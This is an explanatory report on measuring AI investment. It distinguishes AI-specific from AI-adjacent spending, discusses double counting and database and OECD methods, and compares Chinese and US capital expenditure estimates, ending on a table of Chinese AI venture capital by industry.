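# How China and the United States invest in AI models and in robots, vehicles and chips

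## What counts as investment in AI, and what is only adjacent to it?

Investment in artificial intelligence (AI) is the money that companies, investors and governments put into building AI systems and the equipment those systems run on. American and Chinese companies control nearly all of the largest AI model developers, and commentators often use the two countries' spending as a rough gauge of who is ahead. The size of the gap depends heavily on which spending is counted. According to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026), a research team affiliated with China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, put China's 2026 spending at about one-eighth of America's by the capital expenditure of major technology firms, and at about one-quarter by total AI-related spending. Capital expenditure, or capex, is a company's spending on long-lived assets such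 as buildings, servers and chips.

Both ratios can be right because they count different investments, and there is no official rule for choosing between them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies that helps to set statistical standards, notes that AI investment does not yet have a standard definition as a separate asset category. Its paper *Measuring AI investment* treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and so counts skills, data and organisational capital alongside research and hardware. That scope suits a study of how AI spreads through an economy, but it is too broad for comparing how much two countries invest in AI models themselves.

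AI-specific spending goes into developing, training and running AI models, including the data centres and chips that companies buy for that purpose. AI-adjacent spending goes into industries that supply AI or build it into products but do not mainly produce AI models, such as the chip, robot and vehicle industries.

### The layers, and who pays for them

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* divides the industry into eight layers, from raw materials and energy up to devices and software applications. Most of the money in dispute goes to chipmaking equipment, chips, data centres, models and products.

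Chipmaking equipment means the machines that print, etch and coat silicon wafers. Chip manufacturers buy them, and a plant for the most advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026). In the United States, private manufacturers pay, with public incentives under the CHIPS Act supporting some of the new plants. In China, the state pays a larger share. Its best-known fund for this is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, which the government has raised in three phases since 2014. Rhodium Group puts the third phase at $47.5 billion. Beijing gives its heaviest support to semiconductors, according to MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*. Much of the money goes abroad, since foreign toolmakers still hold roughly three-quarters of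 the Chinese equipment market.

Chip design and chip manufacture are separate businesses. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design most American AI chips and pay other firms to make them, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, so a large part of the factory investment behind American AI appears in neither country's total. Since 2020, export controls (American legal limits on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China) have gradually stopped Chinese AI chip designers from doing the same. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, depends on the domestic manufacturer SMIC. China therefore has to finance manufacturing that American firms can buy from abroad.

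Data centres turn chips into compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. The main American buyers are the "hyperscalers", very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which own data centres and rent out capacity. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu do the same in China, but the rating agency Moody's considers them smaller in revenue and more reliant on debt (Caixin Global, 2026). China's state telecoms operators also build data centres. Chinese platforms often rent their data centres from landlords, the largest of which leases out a fifth of national capacity, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). Several of the biggest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, so researchers have fewer public accounts to read.

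At the model layer, developers pay for researchers and for compute. They use the compute for training, which adjusts a model's parameters on large amounts of data, and for inference, which is running the finished model to answer requests. OpenAI and Anthropic own no large data centres and rent most of their compute, while Google and Meta build their own centres. China has a similar mix, with start-ups such as DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax alongside in-house teams at Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Public money also supports Chinese developers. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) lists vouchers for subsidised compute, state-backed laboratories and an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups.

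Customers start to pay at the product layer, through subscriptions, software contracts or the price of a machine. Many of the Chinese programmes on RAND's list aim at embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts through a robot, drone or self-driving vehicle. They include a national venture fund, robotics programmes, pilot zones for autonomous vehicles and local government purchases of drones. American makers of such machines rely more on their own revenues and private investors. A single firm can also invest in more than one layer. Carpinelli and colleagues count Tesla, a carmaker, among the companies investing heavily in data centres for their own use.

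### Kinds of money

Venture capital, the money investors pay for shares in young private companies, makes up much of what databases report as private AI investment. That measure covers investment in privately held companies classified as AI companies and leaves out most of what established firms spend on themselves. For example, when Microsoft builds a data centre with its own cash, the spending is capital expenditure (capex) and does not appear in venture databases.

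Research and development (R&D) covers the wages, experiments and computing that produce new knowledge. It overlaps with other kinds of investment, so some spending can be counted twice. If OpenAI rents Amazon's cloud to train a model, the rent can count as R&D, although it pays for chips that Amazon has already booked as capex.

Governments can give companies grants, which need not be repaid, or loans, which must be. A low-interest loan includes a subsidy, but the subsidy is worth much less than the amount lent. State equity funds buy shares and may recover their money or make a profit. China's government guidance funds are state-initiated equity funds that take stakes in companies in priority industries, usually alongside other investors. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* traces the capital of Chinese government venture funds to taxes, land sales and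 contributions from state-owned partners.

Some of these labels describe where money comes from and others describe what it buys. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* lists corporate investment, government budgets, state-dominated banks, and equity markets with state-backed venture funds as four major sources. Adding these together would count some money twice, because companies borrow from the banks to make the corporate investment.

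### Totals, pledges and fundraising

Stanford SCCEI reports that Chinese government venture funds put $912 billion into strategic industries over about a decade. That averages about $91 billion a year, and AI is only one of those industries. Comparing the accumulated total with a single year of American capital spending would be badly misleading.

The same mistake can happen with plans. Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* compared that five-year total with $725 billion of spending by American companies in a single year. Trivium China (2026) calculated that the plan amounts to about $60 billion a year. The plan was also still a draft, and it excluded private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent.

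A pledge is a statement about future spending. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would invest 380 billion yuan ($57 billion) over three years, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, puts the company's actual investment at 126 billion yuan in the fiscal year to March 2026, roughly the first year of the programme. That is a third of the pledge, so Alibaba looks to be on schedule, though BOFIT's figure covers all the company's investment, which went only "largely" to cloud computing and data centres. Counting the whole pledge as that year's spending would have overstated it threefold. The same problem arises with American pledges such as OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, which RAND compares with Chinese companies' spending at "$100–500 billion", a range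 so wide that it can only describe an intention.

Raising money is different again from using it. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 179 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026, against about 9 billion in 2025, according to the World Journal's *中衝刺AI基建 今年資本支出倍增至9320億 仍比不上美國*, which summarises a Rhodium Group study. Their spending need not have risen twentyfold. Cash from a share sale may sit in a bank for years before it pays for anything. (The comparison is also uneven: the 2026 figure includes stock-market listings and later share sales, while the 2025 figure covers private equity and venture capital.)

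### The adjacency test

Spending is AI-specific if it would not happen without AI models. Spending that would happen anyway is AI-adjacent only if the industry also supplies AI or builds it into its products. This second condition excludes industries such as baking, which would also exist without AI.

Spending on a data centre full of AI accelerators, the chips that perform the calculations behind training and inference in parallel, is AI-specific. Carpinelli and colleagues put the cost of one modern rack, with 72 such chips and its share of the building, power and cooling, at about $4.5 million. Ordinary web hosting runs on cheaper racks of general-purpose processors, so hardly anyone would buy an accelerator rack without AI models to run. But not everything a cloud company builds can be counted as AI investment, because conventional services probably still bring in most cloud revenue and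 the hyperscalers do not publish the split.

A factory making older-generation chips for cars is only adjacent to AI. These chips manage power, read sensors and control motors, and carmakers needed them long before today's AI models. The factory counts as adjacent because its chips also go into AI-enabled machines. Rhodium Group estimates that one humanoid robot might contain around 1,000 such chips.

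A conventional welding robot is clearly adjacent to AI. It repeats a path that an engineer programmed, and factories would buy it with or without AI. If the manufacturer adds a camera and a trained model that finds the seam to be welded, the cost of developing that model is AI-specific, while the arm, the motors and most of the purchase price remain adjacent.

The test is hard to apply to the robotaxi company. The company could not exist without a model that can drive, so on a strict reading all its spending is AI-specific. But adjacent spending is defined by output, and the company sells rides, which suggests that its spending is adjacent. Much of its money may also go on vehicles, sensors, depots and staff. A workable compromise is to apply the test to each item of spending instead of to the firm, so that the driving model and the computing behind it count as AI-specific and the fleet counts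 as adjacent. This is a convention, and counting the fleet as AI-specific would not be a factual error.

Shared factories raise a different problem. SMIC's most advanced production lines make processors for Huawei's phones as well as AI chips, and Rhodium Group's projections for 2027 assume that AI accounts for between 25% and 50% of that capacity. Phones alone would justify some of those lines, but not all of the expansion. AI demand can also increase investment in products that aren't made for AI. The large memory makers have shifted capacity towards memory for AI chips, which has created a shortage of ordinary memory and raised its price. This has given the Chinese producer CXMT more revenue with which to expand. Without AI models, CXMT would probably still build its next ordinary memory plant, but perhaps later or smaller, and nobody can observe what it would have done. In such cases,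 it is most accurate to count a share of the spending as AI investment, with a wide margin of error.

### One dollar, counted three times

Even when every item is correctly classified as AI investment or as adjacent to it, adding up the amounts can count the same money more than once. Companies along the supply chain sell to one another, and each company's price includes the costs of the company before it.

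In this example, the numbers are invented and nobody makes a profit. A chipmaker spends $40 million on a factory and sells all the factory's chips to a cloud company for $70 million. That price covers the factory and $30 million of materials and wages. The cloud company spends another $30 million on electricity, buildings and staff, and charges a model developer $100 million to use the chips until they wear out.

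| Payment (invented figures) | Amount | Already counted further up the chain | New spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker builds factory | $40m | $0 | $40m |
| Cloud company buys chips | $70m | $40m | $30m |
| Model developer pays cloud fees | $100m | $70m | $30m |
| Sum | $210m | $110m | $100m |

Careless counting gives a total of $210 million of AI investment, although the resources invested were worth $100 million. That total includes the $40 million for the factory three times. If the developer first raised the $100 million from venture investors and a database adds that too, the total reaches $310 million.

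To avoid double counting, we can count only the value each firm adds, or count spending at a single point in the chain. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) illustrates the first method with a hypothetical. Nvidia pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make a chip and sells it for $40,000 to a foreign server maker, which charges an American data-centre owner $50,000. The three payments sum to $100,000, but the total value added is $50,000. Nvidia adds $30,000 of that and foreign firms add the other $20,000, so American data-centre spending can exceed the American production it pays for.

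Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, apply the idea to the whole sector. They imagine all AI activity on an island that buys inputs from everyone else. They add up the AI services the island sells and the models it trains, treating the training as investment in "model capital", and then subtract electricity and labour. The island imports its chips and data centres, so these cancel out. For the United States in 2025, this gives $110 billion of training compute plus $164 billion of AI services, less about $23 billion of inputs, or roughly $251 billion. This total measures output, so it should not be treated as an alternative estimate of capex.

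Counting both the purchase of equipment and the rent paid for it can greatly overstate investment. Carpinelli and colleagues report that renting the $4.5 million rack for one year costs between $6.6 million and $10.1 million, so including the rent would more than double the apparent investment within a year. In its estimate for China, the China Finance 40 Forum adds $160 billion of capex to $60 billion of model training and inference. The $220 billion total is sound if the $60 billion pays for salaries and electricity, but it is too high by any part of the $60 billion that pays rent for data centres already counted in the $160 billion.

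Leasing makes AI investment especially hard to measure in China. Counting only the platforms' capex leaves out buildings that landlords paid for, but adding the landlords' construction costs to the platforms' rent counts those buildings twice.

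## How do researchers decide which money is AI money?

Researchers almost never see the internal company accounts they would need to apply the adjacency test item by item, so they use shortcuts. Market databases label whole companies as AI companies and count all the money those companies raise. Economists at the OECD and the European Commission start from a country's total spending in categories such as software and research, and multiply each total by an estimated AI share.

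### Labelling whole companies

The most widely quoted figures for private AI investment appear in the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. They come from Quid, a company that analyses large collections of text. Quid starts with more than 8 million company profiles, mostly from the financial database Capital IQ, and fills gaps from Crunchbase, a directory of start-ups. It then selects companies whose descriptions or websites mention "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning" at least once. From these, it keeps the companies that have raised more than $1.5 million and adds up their funding. Quid does not estimate how much of a company's money goes to AI, so it counts each funding round in full.

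"Private investment" in these data means sales of new shares or new debt to selected investors. Stanford HAI also publishes a broader "corporate investment" figure, which adds acquisitions, minority stakes and stock-market listings. Worldwide, corporate investment was $582 billion in 2025 and private investment was $345 billion, so readers need to check which figure a headline uses.

Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2026), which republishes part of Quid's data on private AI investment, notes that the data leave out listed companies and firms' internal spending, as other measures of private AI investment do. Such measures can also miss money spent by start-ups. DeepSeek built its early models with money from High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind it, which a database of funding rounds can't record.

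State money is harder to classify. Stanford HAI cautions that Quid's private investment figures do not account for government-backed funding such as China's guidance funds, yet the appendix to its report lists minority stakes held by governments among the investments in Quid's data. It is therefore unclear how much of a funding round Quid counts when a guidance fund invests alongside private investors. Undisclosed sums leave a smaller gap, since 324 of the 5,505 private funding events that Quid recorded for 2025 have no published amount.

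The search can also include too much. Because investors like AI, companies have a reason to mention it on their websites whatever they make. Quid's worldwide total for 2025 includes $7.9 billion for autonomous vehicles, $7.8 billion for robotics, $5.3 billion for defence and $4.4 billion for semiconductors, which together make up about 7% of the total. Some of that money pays for driving models and robot software, which would still count under the adjacency test, but some pays for hardware. The search could also miss a small Chinese firm with a Chinese website and little detail in its English profile, because all four search terms are English.

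PitchBook, a financial-data company, sorts companies by industry and then adds tags for themes that cut across industries, such as AI. The tags depend on PitchBook's judgement of what a company does, so they are harder for an outsider to reproduce than Quid's keyword search, which anyone could in principle rerun. In a PitchBook note, *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market*, Tng and George (2026) count $11.0 billion of Chinese venture deals in AI for 2024. Of this, $5.7 billion went to software, $0.9 billion to computer hardware, $0.8 billion to semiconductors, and the remaining $3.6 billion, about a third, to companies in other industries.

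### Avatr and Anduril

A large part of that remainder is probably one carmaker. Avatr raised $1.53 billion in December 2024, which puts it second in Tng and George's table of the largest Chinese AI deals since 2023. The table describes the company as a "manufacturer of intelligent electric vehicles designed for sustainable mobility". No Chinese model developer in the table raised as much in a single round. (First place goes to Rokid, a maker of augmented-reality gadgets and robotics software, with $2.0 billion. Model developers account for six of the ten deals but only 46% of the money.)

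Most of Avatr's $1.53 billion round fails the adjacency test for AI-specific spending. Money spent developing the driver-assistance software in its cars would count. But people would buy electric cars without that software, and carmakers spend most of their money on factories, tooling, parts and marketing. Outsiders can't see how Avatr divided the money. If a tenth went to AI, PitchBook's method overstates the AI investment in this deal by nearly $1.4 billion.

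Excluding Avatr reverses the trend for the whole market. With Avatr included, Chinese AI venture investment fell from $11.0 billion in 2024 to $10.5 billion in 2025. Without Avatr, which made up about 14% of the 2024 total, investment rose 11%, from about $9.5 billion to $10.5 billion. This is a rough check, because the 2025 figure presumably contains some adjacent companies as well. Quid's data also show growth, with Chinese private AI investment up 32% in the same year.

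American totals contain similar companies. Anduril, a private defence company, makes drones, missiles and surveillance towers that run on software it markets as AI. In August 2024 it announced a $1.5 billion funding round, almost the same size as Avatr's, and plans for a very large weapons factory. A keyword search for "AI" would very likely pick up Anduril and count the whole round as AI investment, including the money for the factory. Anduril fits the label better than Avatr does, since an autonomous drone needs a model to work. But Anduril spends much of its money on hardware, which would count as adjacent under the test.

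The labelling error is similar in the two cases, but it would change China's total much more than the American one. Quid's growth rates imply private AI investment of about $110 billion in the United States and $9.4 billion in China for 2024. Anduril's round would be 1.4% of the American total and Avatr's 16% of the Chinese one. If Quid counted both, removing them would raise the American lead from about 12 to 1 to about 14 to 1. So a loose definition of an AI company can make China's investment look closer to America's, even when it is applied equally to both countries.

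### Weighting broad categories of spending

Labelling a company as AI or not AI counts either all of its money or none of it. The alternative is to treat most spending as partly AI and estimate the share, as Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025) do for the OECD and the European Commission in *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*.

The method has two steps. The first is to collect a country's total spending on ten items, mostly from official statistics. The second is to multiply each total by an AI intensity coefficient, the estimated share of that spending that is attributable to AI. The national figure is the sum:

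AI investment = (c₁ × S₁) + (c₂ × S₂) + … + (c₁₀ × S₁₀)

Here S is the total spending on an item and c is its coefficient. The ten items fall into four categories.

| Category | Items | Source of the coefficient | Share of EU result, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Pay of IT specialists; pay of university teachers; company training | University places in AI relative to IT specialists; AI's share of degree programmes; AI's share of patents | 41% |
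| Data and equipment | Computer hardware; software and databases; telecoms equipment | AI patents relative to IT and communications patents | 37% |
| Research and development | All R&D | Average of AI's share of patents and its share of scientific publications | 13% |
| Other intellectual property | Organisational capital; brands; design | AI's share of patents | 9% |

To estimate Germany's AI research spending, for example, Fonteneau and colleagues average AI's share of German patents (2.5%) and scientific publications (15.1%). They multiply total German R&D spending by this coefficient, 8.8%. The result for 2023 is €10.8 billion, which implies total R&D of roughly €123 billion.

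The method gives €257 billion of AI investment for the whole EU in 2023, with a range of €220 billion to €294 billion. Private organisations account for 73% of it. The total is more than ten times Quid's figure for private AI investment in Europe in 2025, mainly because it includes salaries, software and equipment throughout the economy. IT specialists' pay alone makes up 39% of the total.

Estimates of AI investment depend heavily on definitions. AI Watch, a European Commission project, earlier put the EU's AI investment in 2020 at between €12.7 billion and €16 billion. The newer figure for 2023 is at least 16 times higher. In the newer data, AI spending on software and databases rose by 142% between 2019 and 2023, and AI research spending by only 13%. Actual spending therefore cannot have grown 16-fold, and most of the jump must come from a wider scope and different coefficients. The change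 also matters politically because the EU had set a target of €20 billion a year by 2030. *What gets measured gets managed*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, describes that target as largely met in 2023.

### Where the coefficients come from

The method's weak point is its assumption that patents track spending. If 20% of a country's IT patents concern AI, the method counts 20% of the country's spending on computers, software and telecoms equipment as AI investment. But companies buy much of that equipment from abroad and may patent nothing.

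The method gives implausible results for some small countries. Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia had no AI patents in the data, so their estimated AI investment in hardware, software and telecoms equipment is zero. Lithuania's estimate is too high. Fonteneau and colleagues define AI patents separately from IT patents, and Lithuania had four AI patents for every three IT patents, which gives it a coefficient of 1.333. As a result, its estimated AI spending on software is €1.7 billion, more than its total software spending of about €1.3 billion.

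The largest item depends on the skills coefficient, which is also rough. No country-level count of AI specialists was available, so the estimate uses the number of university places in programmes with AI content instead. By this measure, 57% of Romania's IT specialists work on AI, which accounts for nearly all of the country's estimated AI investment.

Another weakness is that the calculation applies patents from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT was released, to spending from 2023. The estimate for data and equipment fell in 2023, which Fonteneau and colleagues attribute largely to a decline in AI's share of patents. A company that bought the same servers as the year before would therefore have appeared to invest less in AI. The method also leaves out power plants and grids, although energy is a growing part of what AI costs.

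Recalculating the results with a second set of coefficients that relies less on patents lowered the EU total by only 6%, to €242 billion, so the overall figure seems fairly reliable. The ranking of countries was less stable. Although actual spending was unchanged, the estimate for the Netherlands fell from €24.3 billion to €19.5 billion, while Italy's rose from €21.2 billion to €23.7 billion, putting Italy in third place instead of the Netherlands.

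Nobody appears to have applied the full framework to China or the United States. For the United States, Fonteneau and colleagues cover only R&D, data and equipment, and estimate investment of €314 billion in 2023, compared with €129 billion for the EU on the same items. They leave China to future work. The nearest equivalent they cite for China is a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. CSET multiplied Chinese public R&D spending by AI shares derived from research funding programmes, so its estimate excludes private investment, including data centres, chip factories and vehicles.

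Extending the method to China would require new coefficients as well as new spending data. The patent data include only applications filed under an international treaty, so they would miss inventions that Chinese companies protect only at home. The Chinese coefficient would therefore reflect the minority of firms that seek patents abroad. Fonteneau and colleagues warn that differences in patent rules matter when they compare Europe with the United States, and this warning would apply even more strongly to China.

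### How one coefficient can reverse a ranking

The share of each type of spending that researchers count as AI matters most when two countries spend on different things. In an invented example, Northland spends mainly on data centres and models, and Southland spends mainly on chip factories and vehicles. An analyst counts 90% of spending on data centres and models as AI, and 10% of spending on vehicles and robots, but is unsure what share of chip factory spending to count.

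| Invented figures | AI share | Northland | Southland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and models | 90% | $60bn | $30bn |
| Chip factories | 25% or 50% | $20bn | $80bn |
| Vehicles and robots | 10% | $20bn | $70bn |
| **AI investment, chips at 25%** | | **$61bn** | **$54bn** |
| **AI investment, chips at 50%** | | **$66bn** | **$74bn** |

If 25% of chip investment counts as AI, Northland leads by $7 billion, but at 50% Southland leads by $8 billion. The lead changes at about 37%. Rhodium Group assumes a similar range for AI's share of SMIC's advanced capacity. The share of vehicle and robot investment counted as AI can also change the order. With the chip share held at 25%, Southland takes the lead once the vehicle and robot share passes 24%.

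The gap between the countries is the sum of each coefficient multiplied by the difference in their spending on that category. Southland spends $60 billion more on chip factories, so each percentage point on the chip coefficient changes the gap by $0.6 billion. If both countries spent the same amount on chip factories, an error in the chip coefficient would not affect the gap. An analyst comparing China and the United States should therefore work hardest on the coefficients for the categories where their spending differs most.

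Raising every coefficient by the same proportion would not change the order either, because both totals would grow at the same rate. Fonteneau and colleagues produced the published range for the EU, €220 billion to €294 billion, by lowering all the coefficients together and then raising them all together. The range therefore gives some indication of the size of the total, but it is a weak test of the ranking.

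The example also uses the same coefficients for both countries, which may be unfair. A chip plant that mostly supplies AI data centres deserves a higher coefficient than one that mostly supplies carmakers. Separate coefficients would be more accurate if there were good evidence for each country, but without it they give an analyst another way to reach almost any answer.

### Official categories

Official statistics may eventually replace some of this guesswork. In March 2025 the UN Statistical Commission adopted a new edition of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook behind GDP figures. It is the first edition to recognise AI as an asset, which it classes as computer software. Fonteneau and colleagues expect the first national estimates by 2029 or 2030, and expect them to be conservative because statisticians will value AI systems mainly by what they cost to make. Statisticians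 will record the cost of producing training data separately, under data, so the official figure for AI systems will not include everything a developer spends on a model.

China has an official category called the "core AI industry". The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) set targets for the industry's "scale" of more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion yuan by 2025 and 1 trillion yuan by 2030. Scale here roughly means sales, which can differ widely from investment. A young model developer may invest heavily for years before it sells much, while an established camera maker may sell a lot and invest little. Core-industry figures therefore can't be used to measure Chinese AI investment or be compared with American capital spending.

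The category is also wider than its name suggests. The plan gives no exact boundary for the core, but the new AI industries it wants to develop include robots, self-driving cars, drones, virtual-reality equipment, smartphones and wearable devices, as well as AI software and chips. Read broadly, the core could include Avatr's car sales. The plan sets separate targets for "related industries", reaching 10 trillion yuan by 2030. That is ten times the core target, so confusing the two changes the apparent size of China's AI industry tenfold.

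## How much do China and the United States spend on AI?

China is on course to invest between a sixth and a fifth as much as the United States in AI in 2026, measured by capital expenditure. Capital expenditure is the most useful single measure because companies report it in their accounts and much of what the big technology firms now spend goes on data centres and chips. Other published ratios of Chinese to US investment range from about 1:3 to 1:29. Some count money raised instead of money spent, some add government funds, and one probably counts more kinds of spending for China than for the United States.

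Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, puts Chinese capital spending on AI at 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, or 15–20% of the American level. Rhodium puts American data-centre investment at about $800 billion, according to the World Journal. Moody's expects China's leading technology companies to spend $140–165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, and the six largest American cloud companies to spend more than $785 billion in 2026, Caixin Global reports. The China Finance 40 Forum team estimates $220 billion for China and $840 billion for the United States, The Korea Times reported in November 2026.

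Yicai Global's *China's Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely* cites an estimate by the bank UBS of 2025 capital expenditure at leading Chinese internet companies. The widest gaps are in fundraising. Stanford HAI puts private AI investment in 2025 at $12.4 billion for China and $285.9 billion for the United States, and *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) uses the same figures. The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* reports that China International Capital Corporation (CICC), a state-backed investment bank, has published a comparison of venture capital and a broader total that includes state money.

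| Source | Year | What it counts | China | United States | US dollars per Chinese dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICC, in The Star | 2025 | Venture capital in AI | $6bn | $175bn | 29 |
| Stanford HAI, in Stan | 2025 | Private AI investment | $12.4bn | $285.9bn | 23 |
| UBS, in Yicai Global | 2025 | Capex of leading internet companies | $57bn | Not given | About 10 |
| China Finance 40 Forum, in The Korea Times | 2026 | Capex of major technology firms | Not given | Not given | About 8 |
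| Rhodium Group | 2026 | AI capex | $139bn | About $800bn | 5 to 7 |
| Moody's, in Caixin Global | 2026 | Capex of leading technology companies | $140–165bn | Over $785bn | 5 to 6 |
| China Finance 40 Forum, in The Korea Times | 2026 | AI-related spending, including training and inference in China | $220bn | $840bn | 3.8 |
| CICC, in The Star | "Recent years" | Private and state AI spending | $165bn | $563bn | 3.4 |

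### Capital expenditure

Rhodium estimates Chinese capex for 2026 at $139 billion, Moody's at $140–165 billion and the Forum at $160 billion. Lu Ting, chief China economist at the bank Nomura, puts Chinese AI investment at just over 1 trillion yuan ($148 billion) a year, according to the South China Morning Post. The four estimates are close, but this is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems, because all four probably start from the same company accounts and spending plans.

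Those accounts support a ratio of about this size. In the quarter to June 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu reported combined capex of 131.9 billion yuan, or about $19.5 billion. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft reported $107.9 billion, 5.5 times as much. This is only a rough check, since it covers all capex, including any unrelated to AI. It also leaves out Amazon in the United States and, in China, ByteDance, the privately held company behind TikTok.

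ByteDance may be missing from Rhodium's estimate too. Rhodium Group describes the 932 billion yuan as China's AI capex, but Stan describes it as the spending of 13 listed companies, which would exclude ByteDance because it is unlisted. Rhodium's description seems more likely. The World Journal puts the capex of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, the biggest investors among the 13, at 208 billion yuan for the first half of 2026. For the 13 to reach 932 billion by December, those three would have to spend far more in the second half, or the other ten would have to spend about as much as the three. If the figure does cover only the 13, China's true share is above Rhodium's 15–20%.

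The Forum's ratio of one to eight covers only major technology firms, which excludes a larger share of Chinese spending than of American spending. One-eighth of Moody's American figure is about $98 billion. If Chinese technology firms spend that much, the remaining $62 billion of the Forum's $160 billion, nearly 40%, comes from others, such as the telecoms operators and data-centre landlords. Subtracting Moody's American figure from the US total of $840 billion leaves $55 billion, or less than 7%. These shares mix two sources and are approximate, but they show why comparing only technology giants understates Chinese investment.

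Older forecasts give wider gaps. Hindustan Times' *How China gets better bang for its buck than America in AI*, from August 2026, says Chinese technology companies are investing less than a tenth as much in data centres as American ones, and gives a forecast of more than $740 billion for the American companies. A tenth of $740 billion is close to Goldman Sachs' forecast, made late in 2025, that China's leading internet companies would put more than $70 billion into AI in 2026, according to Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. But Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu alone spent about $31 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the market had expected in January, so a ratio of one to ten for the year looks out of date.

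Capex also excludes some of what Chinese companies spend to make up for having fewer good chips. As the Hindustan Times article points out, a developer that can't buy Nvidia's best chips may pay engineers to get more out of weaker ones. That money appears in the accounts as salaries.

### The Forum's extra $60 billion

The Forum gets its one-to-four ratio by adding $60 billion of spending on model training and inference to China's $160 billion of capital spending. The comparison is fair only if the American $840 billion also includes training and inference, and The Korea Times does not say whether it does.

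The Forum's American total of $840 billion probably does not include training and inference. Rhodium's $800 billion and Moody's $785 billion cover capex alone, which leaves only $40–55 billion of the Forum's total for anything else. Korinek and McKelvey put American training compute at $110 billion in 2025, not counting inference. A total that included both should be far above $840 billion.

To make the comparison fairer, we can remove the $60 billion from the Chinese side, which leaves $160 billion against $840 billion, or 19%, inside Rhodium's range. Or we can add the missing item to the American side. Just the $110 billion for training raises the American total to $950 billion, and Chinese spending falls from 26% to 23% of American spending. The true percentage would be lower still, because American companies also pay for inference and are very likely spending more on training in 2026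 than in 2025.

The $60 billion may also include rent for data centres already counted in the $160 billion, in which case some Chinese computing would be counted twice. Rent for data centres abroad would not be counted twice, but the Forum describes its total as domestic spending. China's total is therefore between $160 billion and $220 billion, and one-quarter is best read as an upper limit on its share.

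### Adding state money

CICC's totals of $165 billion and $563 billion give China a larger share, 29%, partly because they include government spending. The Star says only that the totals cover "recent years", and they can be read in two ways.

CICC's totals may cover 2025 alone. CICC puts American venture investment in AI at $175 billion that year and says American big technology companies spent six times as much as Chinese ones. Six times Moody's estimate of $65 billion for China is $390 billion, and adding the venture capital gives $565 billion, almost exactly CICC's American total. But this leaves no room for American government spending, which CICC says it included, so the match may be a coincidence. The totals may instead cover several years, but then they must leave out most capex, because 2025 alone would otherwise account for the whole American total. Until CICC's years are known,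 its ratio should not be used alongside annual figures.

A Bank of America forecast implied that the state would provide more than half of China's AI capex in 2025, but it is weak evidence for the state's share. Tech Wire Asia (2025) reported in June 2025 that the bank expected $84–98 billion of Chinese AI capex that year, including $56 billion from the government and $24 billion from internet companies. Six months later, UBS put the capex of leading Chinese internet companies at $57 billion, more than twice Bank of America's figure for them, though some of the difference may be capex unrelated to AI.

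### Three figures for Chinese venture capital

Estimates of Chinese AI fundraising in 2025 range from $6 billion (CICC) to $12.4 billion (Stanford HAI), with PitchBook estimating $10.5 billion.

Stanford HAI's total differs slightly from PitchBook's because Quid, which supplies Stanford HAI's data, counts private debt as well as shares, while PitchBook counts only venture deals. Quid's total should therefore be somewhat higher.

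CICC's $6 billion is harder to explain because CICC cites PitchBook as a source, together with FactSet, which is best known for data on listed companies. Timing may explain part of the gap, because databases often add deals months after they close. CICC published its note early in 2026, whereas Tng and George count deals that PitchBook had recorded by 12 April 2026. CICC may also have used a narrower category. PitchBook's figures for software and chips add up to $5.8 billion, but there is no evidence that CICC counted only those two.

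CICC's figure of $6 billion for China in 2025 looks too low. Bamboo Works reports that Chinese AI start-ups raised more than 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion) in the first quarter of 2026, up 185% on a year earlier. That implies they raised about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2025, nearly as much as CICC's figure for the whole year. Using PitchBook's later figure for China and CICC's $175 billion for the United States, the ratio is about 1 to 17 instead of 1 to 29.

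Even at 1 to 17, the fundraising gap is much wider than the gap in capex. OpenAI and Anthropic raise very large sums from outside investors, whereas the parent companies of China's leading model developers funded them from their own cash flow, according to the UBS report in Yicai Global. Venture databases leave that money out, so fundraising figures overstate the American lead in AI spending.

### What the venture money pays for

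PitchBook's breakdown by industry gives some evidence on whether Chinese investors favour AI-adjacent companies.

| Chinese AI venture capital (PitchBook) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 12 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | $5.7bn (52%) | $4.2bn (40%) | $3.0bn (33%) |
| Computer hardware | $0.9bn (8%) | $2.7bn (26%) | $1.9bn (21%) |
| Semiconductors | $0.8bn (7%) | $1.6bn (15%) | $0.1bn (1%) |
| Other industries (remainder) | $3.6bn (33%) | $2.0bn (19%) | $4.1bn (45%) |
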